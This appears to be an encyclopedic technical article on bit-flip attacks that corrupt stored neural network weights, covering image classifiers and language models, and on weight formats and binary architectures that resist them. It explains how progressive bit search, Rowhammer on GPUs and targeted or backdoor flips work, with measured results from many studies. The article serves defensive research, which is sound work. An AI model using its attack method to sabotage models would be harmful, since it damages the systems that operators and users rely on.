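# Neural network weight formats and architectures that resist bit-flip attacks

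## What a flipped bit does to a stored weight

A bit-flip attack changes selected bits of a neural network's stored parameters so that the network fails or misbehaves. The attacker does not change the inputs, the program or the training data. Research on these attacks took its current form around 2019, when researchers showed that flipping about a dozen bits, out of tens of millions, could reduce a good image classifier to guessing. Defenders can protect the memory with error-correcting hardware or integrity checks, or they can design a network that still works when some of its bits are wrong. The second approach needs no special hardware and can be combined with the first, but it usually lowers accuracy, uses more memory or slows the network down.

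### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum. The results, called activations, are the next layer's input. The last layer, or output head, produces one score for each possible answer. In an image classifier, the answers are classes such as "hen" or "goose", and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which this prediction is correct.

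Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and training uses these gradients to determine how to adjust the weights. An attacker who has a copy of the network can compute the same gradients and use them to find weight changes that increase the loss.

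Most experiments in this field use two sets of labeled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in 10 classes, so random guessing gives 10%. Most of the attacked networks belong to a few well-known families (ResNet, VGG, MobileNet) that differ in how their layers connect.

### Eight bits and a sign

Trained weights start out as fractions in floating-point format. Quantization replaces them with small integers that share a scale factor, which saves memory and speeds up the arithmetic. Rakin, He and Fan, in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), used a simple version that much later work has copied. For each layer, with N bits per weight:

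scale = (largest weight in the layer) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

stored integer = weight / scale, rounded to the nearest whole number

With 8 bits the divisor is 127. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.635, the scale is 0.005, and a weight of −0.205 becomes the integer −41.

Computers store such signed integers in a format called two's complement. The eight bits b7 to b0 stand for the value

−128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + 16·b4 + 8·b3 + 4·b2 + 2·b1 + b0

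The top bit is the only one with a negative share, so it also sets the sign. In this format −41 is 11010111, since −128 + 64 + 16 + 4 + 2 + 1 = −41. The damage from a flip depends entirely on which of the eight bits it hits:

| Bit flipped | New pattern | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| b7 (most significant) | 01010111 | 87 | +128 |
| b6 | 10010111 | −105 | −64 |
| b5 | 11110111 | −9 | +32 |
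| b4 | 11000111 | −57 | −16 |
| b3 | 11011111 | −33 | +8 |
| b2 | 11010011 | −45 | −4 |
| b1 | 11010101 | −43 | −2 |
| b0 | 11010110 | −42 | −1 |

Flipping the most significant bit of an 8-bit integer weight changes it by 128 steps, slightly more than the size of the largest weight in the layer. Flipping the lowest bit changes it by one step. The format also limits how large a corrupted weight can be, because every pattern of eight bits encodes a number between −128 and 127. Floating-point formats have a much looser limit, so one flip in the exponent can make a weight extremely large.

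The first row of the table is a real case from *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*, elliothe's public code for the method that Rakin, He and Fan introduced. The target was an 8-bit version of MobileNet-V2, a compact classifier, which labeled 71.1% of ImageNet test images correctly before the attack. The search chose one weight in an early layer and flipped its top bit, changing it from −41 to 87. The loss on the attacker's sample of ten images rose from 1.1 to 13.1, and top-1 accuracy on the whole test set fell to about 0.2%, close to random guessing.

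The position of that weight probably explains much of the collapse. It belongs to a convolution, a layer that slides small filters across the image, and each filter in this layer has only nine weights. One wrong weight therefore distorts the filter badly, and the filter repeats the error at every position in the image. Most networks are less brittle. In the same code's log for ResNet-18, the first flip changed a weight from 21 to −107 and lowered accuracy by two points. The second changed a weight from −1 to 127, and the two flips together lowered accuracy from 69.5% to 59.8%.

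### Finding the bits that matter

Attackers can induce memory faults in several ways, including Rowhammer, undervolting and lasers. Researchers have studied Rowhammer, which disturbs cells in ordinary memory chips, the most in this setting. The danger to a quantized network comes from attackers choosing which bits to flip, because a flip in an arbitrary place does little harm. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) found that a single flip in a quantized weight caused no visible loss of accuracy 99% of the time.

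The standard way to choose them, and so the standard test for a defense, is progressive bit search. It assumes an attacker who knows the network's structure and weights and has a small batch of sample inputs, but no training data. The search runs in rounds:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every stored bit and picks the most influential bit in each layer.
2. It tries each of those candidates in turn, measures the loss that results and puts the bit back.
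3. It permanently flips the candidate that raised the loss most, then starts the next round on the damaged network.

The repetition matters because every flip changes the gradients for the next.

In 2019 Rakin and colleagues used this search on an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 93 million bits of weights. Thirteen flips reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. ResNet-50, with more than 200 million bits, needed only 11 flips. They also tried training the network on a mixture of its intact version and copies with a flipped bit, but this gave no protection. They attributed the failure to the size of the search space, since a network that has learned to tolerate some flips still has millions of other bits to attack. This result is a large part of the case for changing the format or the architecture instead.

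### Who chooses the bits, and to what end

Random faults are the mildest case because no attacker chooses which bits flip. Worn or undervolted memory produces them, and engineers describe them by a bit error rate, the probability that any one stored bit flips. A network can tolerate random faults and still fail after a handful of chosen ones, as ResNet-18 does, so good results at a high bit error rate are weak evidence of security.

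An untargeted attack aims to reduce overall accuracy to the level of guessing, which an operator will notice by checking the network against a few known examples. A targeted attack aims to force a chosen wrong output on certain inputs while leaving the outputs for the rest nearly unchanged. In *T-BFA*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020) made ResNet-18 label every ImageNet "hen" as a "goose" by flipping 27 of its 88 million bits. Accuracy over the whole test set was 59.35%, roughly ten points below normal, so the attack also affected many other inputs. The same paper describes an attack that sends all inputs to one class. Researchers usually call this attack targeted, although it lowers overall accuracy as much as an untargeted one.

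*Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two common, narrower kinds of targeted attack. A backdoor attack makes the network give the chosen answer whenever an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small printed pattern. A sample-wise attack changes the answer for one specific input, and *Aegis* cites one that needs fewer than eight flips on average against an 8-bit ResNet-18. Attacks with different aims depend on different bits, so a defense that weakens untargeted attacks may do nothing against targeted ones.

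An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defense. Any of these kinds of attack can be adaptive. Wang and colleagues assume that such an attacker knows every detail of the defense except the random numbers the defense generates while running. Adaptive attacks are the test that matters for a defense. Progressive bit search optimizes against whatever network it is given, but if a defense adds new components, an attack that ignores them may fail because of problems that a better-informed attacker would quickly fix.

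### How researchers measure robustness

Every evaluation starts from clean accuracy, the accuracy with no bits flipped, because a defense can itself make the network less accurate. Two measures are common for untargeted attacks: the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing, and the accuracy that remains under a fixed flip budget, the number of bits the attacker is assumed able to flip. Targeted attacks are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of intended inputs on which the attacker gets the desired output. Work on language models often replaces accuracy with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

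The number of bit flips an attack needs can vary widely between runs. Rakin and colleagues repeated the search five times on the same 8-bit ResNet-32, with a different random sample of images each time, and needed anywhere from 8 to 31 flips. If a defense doubles or triples the count in a single run, the increase may therefore be due to chance.

The baseline number of flips also varies between papers. For an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the 2019 trials needed 7 to 17 flips, while Yao and colleagues needed 21. *RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which presents a defense that uses two-valued weights and activations, reports 28 for one trained copy of the network and 20 for another, in separate comparisons. Its reported gain of 125 times uses the baseline of 20, and would be 90 times with the baseline of 28. The gain is large either way, but a smaller gain can disappear when the baseline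 changes this much.

### How many flips to assume

Published budgets run from 24 flips to 5,000, and the reasons behind them deserve a closer look than they usually get.

The figure of 24 comes from DeepHammer, which attacked 12 networks on a real machine. The easiest to break, MobileNet-V2, needed 2 flips, and the hardest, ResNet-18, needed 24. That is the most that any of the 12 networks required, but later authors, including Wang and colleagues, have treated it as the most that an attacker can manage. Once the preparation was over, the attack took about five seconds a flip. Yao and colleagues report 66 seconds for a set of 13 flips and 96 seconds for a set of 20.

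Wang and colleagues chose budgets of 50 and 500 bit flips for Aegis, a defense built on extra output heads. In their hardware test, where the attack needed several bits close together in memory, each flip took tens to hundreds of seconds. They therefore estimated that 50 flips would take several hours, and they called an attacker with 500 unrealistically strong. At DeepHammer's pace, 500 flips would take about 40 minutes. The estimates differ so widely because the time depends on where the bits are in memory as much as on how many there are.

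The largest budget, RA-BNN's 5,000 flips, has the weakest justification. RA-BNN argues that nobody could make more in practice, because an earlier experiment flipped 91 bits in about 95 hours, and at that rate 5,000 would take about seven months. But that experiment, reported in *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* (Gruss, Lipp and colleagues, 2017), did not measure how fast an attacker can flip chosen bits. It took 26.1 hours to find 91 memory locations that could flip at all, then another 69.4 hours for a single page of a program to land on one of them, all to produce one useful flip. Three years later, DeepHammer had cut the waiting to seconds. A budget of 5,000 is still a severe test, but the seven-month estimate does not show that it is a safe upper limit.

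Location is the firmer constraint. The 2019 version of progressive bit search assumes that the attacker can flip any bit, but real memory has weak cells only in certain places. This is one reason DeepHammer, which chose only from bits its machine could flip, needed 24 flips on ResNet-18 while the unconstrained search needed 13. Yao and colleagues also repeated their attack with artificially shortened lists of flippable locations. With 1% of the locations left, ResNet-20 kept 15.75% accuracy instead of dropping to 10%, and with 0.1% the attack on it failed. The attack still succeeded at 0.1% on larger networks such as AlexNet and VGG-11. A small network is harder to attack because it occupies few pages of memory, which contain few weak cells.

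Until recently, all of this concerned the main memory of ordinary processors, although most networks run on graphics processors (GPUs). In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card. They found eight flips across four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000 and none on an A100, which uses a different kind of memory. They recommended error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits but slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%.

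A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards of the same generation, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 attack. The new figures approach the worst results for ordinary memory, about 550,000. Error correction is no longer a sufficient defense, because some flips now occur two or three at a time within one protected block. With correction switched on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and the researchers still took over the system.

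These counts are of locations that can flip, and nobody in this work flipped thousands of chosen weight bits. An 8-bit ResNet-18 fills about 12 megabytes. At the density found on the A6000, roughly 114,000 flippable locations per gigabyte, that much memory contains some 1,300, of which perhaps one in eight would fall on a most significant bit. A seven-gigabyte language model would cover about 800,000. Both models therefore have more than enough flippable locations for a budget of 24 or 50 flips. Because the number of locations grows with model size, a budget of 5,000 exceeds what is available to ResNet-18 in any one position in memory but is far below what is available to the language model.

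Attacks on models still use few flips. *TFL* (2026), a targeted attack on language models, stops at 50, although its test machine had about 5.49 million flippable bits. Defenses are also still designed for few flips; *Rotated Robustness* (2026), for example, assumes that flips are sparse and confined to certain places. That assumption is still reasonable for direct attacks on the weights, but not for an attacker who uses flips to take control of the memory system. In *GPUBreach* (2026), altered GPU page tables let the attacker read and write GPU memory freely. Such an attacker can overwrite the whole model, and no weight format can prevent this.

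To be of much use, a defense should arguably withstand 50 flips with a wide margin. Results at 500 and 5,000 flips are valuable because they show how wide that margin is.

### Four links from the flip to the answer

A bit flip causes damage in four stages. First, it changes a stored weight. Second, the weight's input multiplies that change, so a shift of 128 steps has no effect if the input is zero and causes an unusually large error if the input is unusually large. Third, later layers carry the error forward and may amplify or dampen it. Fourth, an output head turns the result into an answer.

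An error in an early layer can grow as it passes through the rest of the network. Rakin and colleagues attacked a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, restricting the search to a single layer each time. Twenty flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10.06%, the level of random guessing, while twenty in the last layer left it at 84.61%. This pattern is not universal. The search spreads its flips more evenly over ResNets, whose shortcut connections let signals bypass layers. In DeepHammer, the three flips that ruined a VGG-11 were all in its last three layers, where a changed weight affects the output almost directly.

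Each defense acts on one of these links. Low-precision, binary, ternary and clustered weights limit how far a flip can move a number. Redundancy repairs or outvotes the altered value, and randomized storage makes it harder to predict which number a flip will change. Rotating a layer's inputs spreads out unusually large values that would multiply the error. Clipping activations stops an oversized value from passing to the next layer, and extra output heads let the network produce its output from a point the error has not reached.

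## How number formats bound the damage from a flip

With eight-bit integers, one bit flip changes a weight by at most about the size of the layer's largest weight. In ordinary floating-point formats, one flip can change a weight so much that it dominates everything else in the layer.

### One exponent bit

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, some exponent bits and some mantissa bits, which together stand for

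value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias)

In a floating-point number, the mantissa holds the digits and the exponent sets the size. FP16, the common 16-bit format, has five exponent bits and a bias of 15. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025), a paper on single-bit attacks against language models, uses the weight 0.5 as an example. FP16 stores 0.5 with an exponent of 01110, or 14, and a mantissa of zeros. Subtracting the bias from the exponent gives 2^(14−15) = 0.5.

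| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit (01110 to 11110) | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit (01110 to 00110) | 0.00195 |
| Lowest exponent bit (01110 to 01111) | 1 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5005 |

The top exponent bit in FP16 adds 16 to the exponent, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. Every FP16 weight smaller than 2 has a 0 in that position, and nearly all trained weights are smaller than 2, so this flip almost always makes the weight larger. FP32 and BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, have eight exponent bits, and the top one adds 128. Flipping it turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinite or stops being a valid number.

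In a 2025 attack on a graphics card, Lin and colleagues cut a classifier's ImageNet accuracy from 80% to under 0.5% by flipping the top exponent bit of one FP16 weight. Flipping mantissa bits had almost no effect on accuracy.

Newer 4-bit floating-point formats move this danger from individual weights to the scales that blocks of weights share, which now provide the wide range. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes two that current hardware supports, MXFP4 and NVFP4. In both, a stored element can only have a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, so an exponent flip changes it by at most 4.5, though a sign flip can do more harm. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) notes that in such block formats, a single flip in the shared exponent distorts the whole block. In MXFP4, 32 elements share one 8-bit exponent, and a flip in its top bit multiplies or divides all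 32 by 2^128. NVFP4 uses a scale with only four exponent bits for every 16 elements, which limits the factor to 256, but it also keeps one FP32 scale for the whole array.

A random flip is less likely to hit a top exponent bit in MXFP4 (one bit in 136) than in BF16 (one in 16), but in MXFP4 such a hit damages 32 weights instead of one. At a given bit error rate, a model has the same expected number of badly damaged weights in either format.

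### Language models that fail on one flip

Most random flips do little to a language model. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected one random flip per trial into three FP16 models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters and tested them on 13 tasks. Average accuracy never fell by more than about five points, but the effect of a flip depended heavily on its position. When they flipped bits in the activations of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on a yes-or-no reading test, accuracy was 62.8% for the top exponent bit and at least 80.5% for every other position. They ranked integer formats best for how well the model recovered, followed by FP16, FP32 and finally BF16, which has as wide an exponent as FP32 in half the bits. *Not All Faults Are Equal* (2026), a study of faults inside a processor's arithmetic units, likewise found the smallest errors with 8-bit floating point and the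 largest from exponent faults.

Accuracy scores may understate the harm from bit flips. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* that random flips visibly worsened the text that models wrote, even where accuracy scores suggested resilience.

Guo and colleagues attacked seven language models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, by choosing which bits to flip. They measured accuracy on a four-way multiple-choice test (MMLU) and a two-way sentiment test (SST-2). In BF16, one chosen flip drove accuracy below chance in all 14 combinations of model and test, usually to zero. A score of zero on a two-way test suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers.

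A modest change in the right weight was enough to produce this result. Guo and colleagues allowed only flips that left the changed weight between the smallest and largest weights already in its layer, which ruled out exponent flips that turn 0.5 into 10^38. They did so partly for stealth, since a simple range check catches a huge weight, and partly because huge weights often crash the program. An unrestricted search on an FP32 model stopped with a numerical error after four flips, with accuracy still at 73%. The restricted attack ranked weights by the gradient multiplied by the largest change that stayed in range.

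*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) reports a similar result for sign-bit flips, which change a weight by exactly twice its magnitude. Two sign flips cut the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to 0%. Exponent flips were even more destructive in language models, and a single chosen flip in each of three reasoning models cut accuracy to 0%.

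Integer weights helped against the attack by Guo and colleagues, but not reliably. When flips were confined to 8-bit integer weights, one flip was enough in 11 of the 14 cases, and the other three cases took three, five and seven flips. The number of dangerous bits fell more clearly on MMLU, where between 8 and 53 different flips could each break a BF16 model, compared with two or none among the 8-bit weights. These counts cover only 100 shortlisted candidates per search, and the gap was less consistent on the sentiment test.

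A model described as "8-bit" also keeps some numbers in floating point. The quantization library in these tests left small arrays, such as biases and normalization weights, in 16 bits because they take up little memory. When Guo and colleagues allowed flips in these arrays too, one flip again succeeded in all 14 cases. A defender who relies on integer weights also has to deal with the values left in floating point.

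### The expected error of an integer weight

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, put the comparison between formats into formulas. They consider one unit of a network, which multiplies inputs x₁, x₂, … by weights w₁, w₂, … and adds the products. Every stored bit flips independently with probability p, the bit error rate. For weights stored as B-bit integers, the derivation takes four steps:

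1. Flipping bit k, counting from zero, moves the integer up or down by 2^k. The square of the change is 4^k either way.
2. The change is therefore a fixed ±2^k with probability p and zero otherwise. Its mean square is p·4^k and its squared mean is p²·4^k, so its variance is p(1−p)·4^k.
3. Independent variances add. Over all the bits of one weight, 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(B−1) comes to (4^B − 1)/3.
4. The input xᵢ multiplies the error in weight wᵢ, and so multiplies its variance by xᵢ². Adding up over all weights gives the squared length of the input, ‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂² + …

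The variance of the output error is therefore

p(1−p) · ((4^B − 1)/3) · ‖x‖²

The full expected squared error has a second term, because flips also shift the weights on average. Flipping every bit of w turns it into −1 − w, a change of −(1 + 2w). If each bit flips with probability p, the average change is p times that, so the second term is p² times the square of the sum of xᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ). Because this term scales with p² instead of p, it is usually negligible at low error rates.

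For 8 bits, (4^B − 1)/3 is 21,845. The top bit contributes 16,384 of that, or three quarters of the expected squared error.

### The same formula in real units

For 4 bits the same factor is only 85, which is 257 times smaller than for 8 bits. But the formula counts in integer steps, and a step in a 4-bit format is much larger than a step in an 8-bit format that covers the same weights. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that 4-bit weights are 257 times as robust in any real network. A summary table in the paper can mislead readers on this point because it lists the largest integer error as growing with 2^B.

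Bacellar and colleagues make this correction in a later theorem. When a layer multiplies its integers by a scale S, the expected squared error is multiplied by S². The next table applies this to a layer whose largest weight is 4, with S set by the scaling rule of Rakin, He and Fan.

| Bits | Factor in integer steps | Size of one step | Factor in real units | Change from a top-bit flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
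| 8 | 21,845 | 0.031 | 21.7 | 4.03 |
| 6 | 1,365 | 0.129 | 22.7 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 85 | 0.571 | 27.8 | 4.57 |

The expected squared error depends on the range of the weights and hardly at all on the number of bits, though it is slightly larger at 4 bits. As B grows, the factor approaches 4/3 times the square of the largest weight, so halving the range cuts the expected squared error to a quarter.

Shorter formats have fewer random flips, but the flips they avoid are mainly in low-order bits, where they do little harm. At a bit error rate of 0.001, a million 8-bit weights have about 8,000 flips and a million 4-bit weights have about 4,000. In both cases, about 1,000 of the flips are in top bits, and those cause most of the error.

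### Where binary weights gain

A binary format stores each weight in one bit, so a flip reverses the weight's sign. In the unscaled version that Bacellar and colleagues analyze, the weights are −1 and +1, and every flip changes a weight by 2. Practical binary networks usually multiply these signs by a scale, often the mean absolute value of the original weights.

Suppose a layer's weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the largest is 4. Their mean absolute value is about 0.8, so the binary version stores every weight as −0.8 or +0.8. A flip moves a weight by 1.6, compared with 4.03 for a top-bit flip in the 8-bit version. The 8-bit flip is larger because the format's range must extend to 4 to represent a few large weights, and a top-bit flip moves any weight by about that much, even a small one.

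For random flips, binary weights reduce the factor in real units from 21.7 to about 2.5, an 8.5-fold improvement in squared error. Part of this improvement comes from binary weights being smaller on average, which also weakens the signal. Relative to the signal, the improvement is about 5.4-fold.

Binary storage reduces the damage from a flip by limiting the range of the weights, and an 8-bit format can do the same. If it clipped every weight at about 1.4, it would have the same expected error per weight as the binary format, but it would distort the roughly 17% of weights that lie further out.

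The gap between floating point and everything else is far larger. Bacellar and colleagues flipped random bits in small networks with one hidden layer of 256 units, trained on images of digits and clothing, spoken keywords and machine sounds, and averaged about 100 trials at each error rate. FP32 and FP16 networks collapsed at a bit error rate of around 10^−5. Binary networks stayed usable up to about 10^−3, and networks built from lookup tables showed no measurable loss at that rate.

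Counting top exponent bits roughly predicts the error rate at which the floating-point networks collapse. The digit network has about 203,000 weights, each with one such bit, so an error rate of 10^−5 flips about two of them. The count would also explain why FP32 and FP16 fail together, since both have one top exponent bit per weight. Bacellar and colleagues found that wider networks fail sooner, with a 1,024-unit version losing nearly 40% accuracy at this rate while a 64-unit version held up. They attribute this to average errors that accumulate across many inputs, but the number of flips may be enough to explain it. On average, about eight top exponent bits would flip in the wide network and about half a bit in the narrow one.

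Converting only part of a network is another option. Huang and colleagues switched one type of layer in Phi-3.5-mini, the one that faults disturbed most, from FP16 to 8-bit integers. With one activation fault per trial, accuracy on the reading test rose from 79.4% to 81.7%. Without faults, it dropped from 84.0% to 82.9%, so the switch helps only where faults are frequent.

### A test on a memory chip

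In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) compared formats under physical faults caused by electromagnetic pulses. They were interested in small embedded devices, but they aimed the pulses at a bare 4-megabyte memory chip and ran the networks on a desktop graphics card. They took four ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11) in FP32, FP16, 8-bit integer and 4-bit integer formats, and split each set of weights into segments that fit on the chip. They stored each segment there, corrupted it with a single pulse, and put it back into an otherwise intact network. This produced 352 damaged networks, which they tested on 4,096 images.

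This was a brutal fault. In an initial scan of the chip, the best probe position corrupted about 15% of all bytes. Floating-point ResNets dropped to nearly random guessing whichever segment the pulse had hit. The integer versions and VGG-11 gave more varied results:

| Network and format | Undamaged | First segment hit | Middle segment hit | Last segment hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
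| ResNet-34, 8-bit | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
| VGG-11, FP32 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 4-bit | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

The clearest comparison between formats comes from damage to the middle of VGG-11, which left the 8-bit network's accuracy unchanged but reduced that of both floating-point versions to chance. No format withstood damage to the first segment. Weights stored in 4 bits did worse than 8-bit integers, which the paper recommends as the best compromise.

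It is hard to generalize from these numbers because the share of the network that each pulse damaged varied with the weight format and the architecture. A segment of fixed size holds twice as many 4-bit weights as 8-bit weights, so each pulse damaged a larger share of the 4-bit network. A segment also made up about a third of the 8-bit ResNet-18 but about a thirtieth of the 8-bit VGG-11.

The second feature is that the pulse often set whole bytes to 11111111 or 11111110. In FP32, such bytes produce enormous values or invalid numbers, and the weights in one ResNet-18 segment went from a range of about −1 to 0.8 to a range of roughly ±3 × 10^38. Read as signed 8-bit integers, the same bytes are −1 and −2, which are close to zero, so these faults probably did about as little harm to 8-bit weights as a fault can. In a 4-bit format, −1 is already a seventh of the largest weight, which may be another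 reason why 4-bit networks did worse. Faults that reversed top bits would have been a harder test of the integer formats.

The pattern also stayed the same after restarts and over several days. The formula assumes that bits flip independently, and on this chip they did not. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe their model as a first approximation for isolated memory errors and say that correlated faults would add further terms.

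### From random flips to chosen ones

Even for random flips, an average can hide rare, severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10^−4. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. *Rotated Robustness* traces such failures to individual bits that could each wreck the model alone. The expected-error formula doesn't account for such bits, because it computes only the error at a single unit, not its effect on later layers.

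An attacker looks for these bits. Galil and colleagues flipped random sign bits in 48 ImageNet classifiers and found that, for many of them, even 100,000 flips did not consistently reduce accuracy, but two chosen sign flips removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in 16-bit language-model files in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* Mean accuracy was 5% after flips in the most damaging group of chosen bits and 57% after random flips.

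To guarantee safety against chosen flips, a defender has to examine the worst case directly. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, built a tool that tries to prove that no permitted flip can change a network's answer anywhere in a given region of inputs. It first computes a cautious estimate of the outputs that flips could cause. If that estimate is too loose, it solves an exact optimization problem. The tool proved that most of the ordinary networks in their benchmark were safe. Those networks had 4- to 8-bit weights and at most 5,120 hidden units, and by default the attacker could alter only one parameter. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Each proof also covers only the region of inputs that was checked.

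The part of the theory that still applies when an attacker chooses the bits is the limit on a single flip. One flip in an 8-bit weight changes a unit's output by at most about the layer's largest weight times the input it multiplies. In the bell-curve example, binary weights lower that limit by a factor of 2.5, from 4.03 to 1.6. If damage grew in proportion to the change in the weights, an attacker would need about 2.5 times as many flips. The binary defense RA-BNN reports an increase of at least 90 times, so most of its resistance must come from something besides the smaller change per flip.

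## Binary weights and activations

RA-BNN resists only some bit-flip attacks, and most of that resistance requires binary activations as well as binary weights.

### Training a network of signs

Replacing each weight of a finished network with +1 or −1 usually ruins its accuracy. Researchers therefore train binary networks with the restriction in place from the start, which they call binarization-aware training. The training program keeps a full-precision copy of every weight and repeats four steps:

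1. It replaces each full-precision weight with its sign, +1 or −1, and multiplies the signs by a scale factor, often the mean absolute value of the weights in a filter. A filter with the weights 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.6 has a scale of 0.3 and becomes 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.3.
2. It runs the network with these binary weights and computes the loss.
3. It estimates how the loss depends on each full-precision weight. The exact gradient is useless here, because the sign function is flat on both sides of zero and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The program uses the gradient of a smoother function instead.
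4. It adjusts the full-precision copy by a small amount. The weight −0.1 may need many such adjustments before it crosses zero and its binary version changes sign.

After training, the program discards the full-precision copy and keeps one bit per weight, plus the scales.

RA-BNN's smoother function changes shape as training goes on. For a weight or activation z, it is

f(z) = k · (√2·t·z − sign(z)·t²z²/2) if |z| < √2/t, and k · sign(z) otherwise

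where k is the larger of 1/t and 1, and t rises from 0.01 to 10 over the course of training. At the start, f is almost a straight line with a slope of about 1.4, so every weight receives a useful gradient. By the end, f equals +1 or −1 except within about 0.14 of zero, and is close to the sign function that the finished network uses.

Flipping a bit in the finished network changes 0.3 to −0.3 or the reverse. Every stored bit is a sign bit, so an attacker can only choose which weights to flip, not which bit position within a weight. This holds only if the deployed software packs each weight into one bit. Research code often keeps the values in a wider format for convenience. For example, elliothe's public code needs an extra conversion step to save its quantized models as 8-bit integers. If a "binary" model stores 0.3 and −0.3 as floating-point numbers, an attacker can again target their exponent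 bits.

### Binary weights alone

He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) were the first to propose binarization as a defense, in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*. They tested binarization-aware training and piecewise clustering, a relaxed version that pulls the weights toward two values without forcing them to take those values. They report that, on CIFAR-10, an attacker needed 19.3 times as many flips to push ResNet-20 below 11% accuracy, and 480.1 times as many for VGG-11.

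Later measurements by some of the same researchers are far less impressive. In a 2025 version of RA-BNN, Rakin and colleagues used progressive bit search to attack three networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many flips reduced each network to about 10% or 11% accuracy, with clean accuracy in parentheses.

| Network | 8-bit | 4-bit | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
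| ResNet-20 | 28 (92.7%) | – | 89 (89.0%) | 1,080 (82.3%) |
| ResNet-18 | 17 (93.7%) | 30 (93.1%) | 157 (93.7%) | 666 (91.1%) |
| VGG-Small | 34 (93.5%) | 26 (90.8%) | 48 (92.3%) | 1,969 (88.8%) |

For ResNet-20 with binary weights, 89 flips is 3.2 times the 8-bit figure, whereas a 19.3-fold gain over the same baseline would have meant about 540 flips. The 1.4-fold gain for VGG-Small is also far below the 480-fold gain for VGG-11, though the networks differ. Wang and colleagues summarize the 2020 result differently, as a gain of 40 to 300 times. None of these papers explains the discrepancies. Differences in how the researchers trained the networks or sampled the attacker's images could account for some of them, but this is a guess.

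The lower figures are safer for a defender to rely on. At least for ResNet-20 and VGG-Small, they roughly match the 2.5-fold gain expected from the smaller change per flip. On VGG-Small, binary weights alone would not withstand even 50 flips.

### Binary activations

The jump in the last column of the table comes from making the activations binary as well. RA-BNN replaces the inputs of every layer with +1 or −1, except in the first layer, which receives the image, and the last, which computes the class scores. The weights are binary in every layer, including the first and last, which designers usually leave in higher precision to protect accuracy.

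For ResNet-20, binary activations raised the number of flips from 89 to 1,080, a factor of 12. The factor was 41 for VGG-Small and only 4 for ResNet-18. Rakin and colleagues also varied the precision of ResNet-20's weights and activations together:

| Bits for weights and activations | Clean accuracy | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.1% | 20 |
| 6 | 91.7% | 18 |
| 4 | 90.3% | 25 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 74 |
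| 1 | 82.3% | 1,080 |

Between 8 and 4 bits, the differences are no larger than the usual variation between runs. Nearly all of the gain comes from the last step, from two bits to one, which lowers accuracy by about three points on top of the seven already lost.

The most likely reason is that binary activations limit the size of errors at every layer. A unit in one of ResNet-20's wider layers, with 3 × 3 filters over 64 channels, has 576 inputs. It adds 576 products, each +1 or −1 before scaling, and passes on only whether the sum is above or below a threshold. If the products are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the sum typically lies within about 24 of zero, and flipping one weight changes it by 2.

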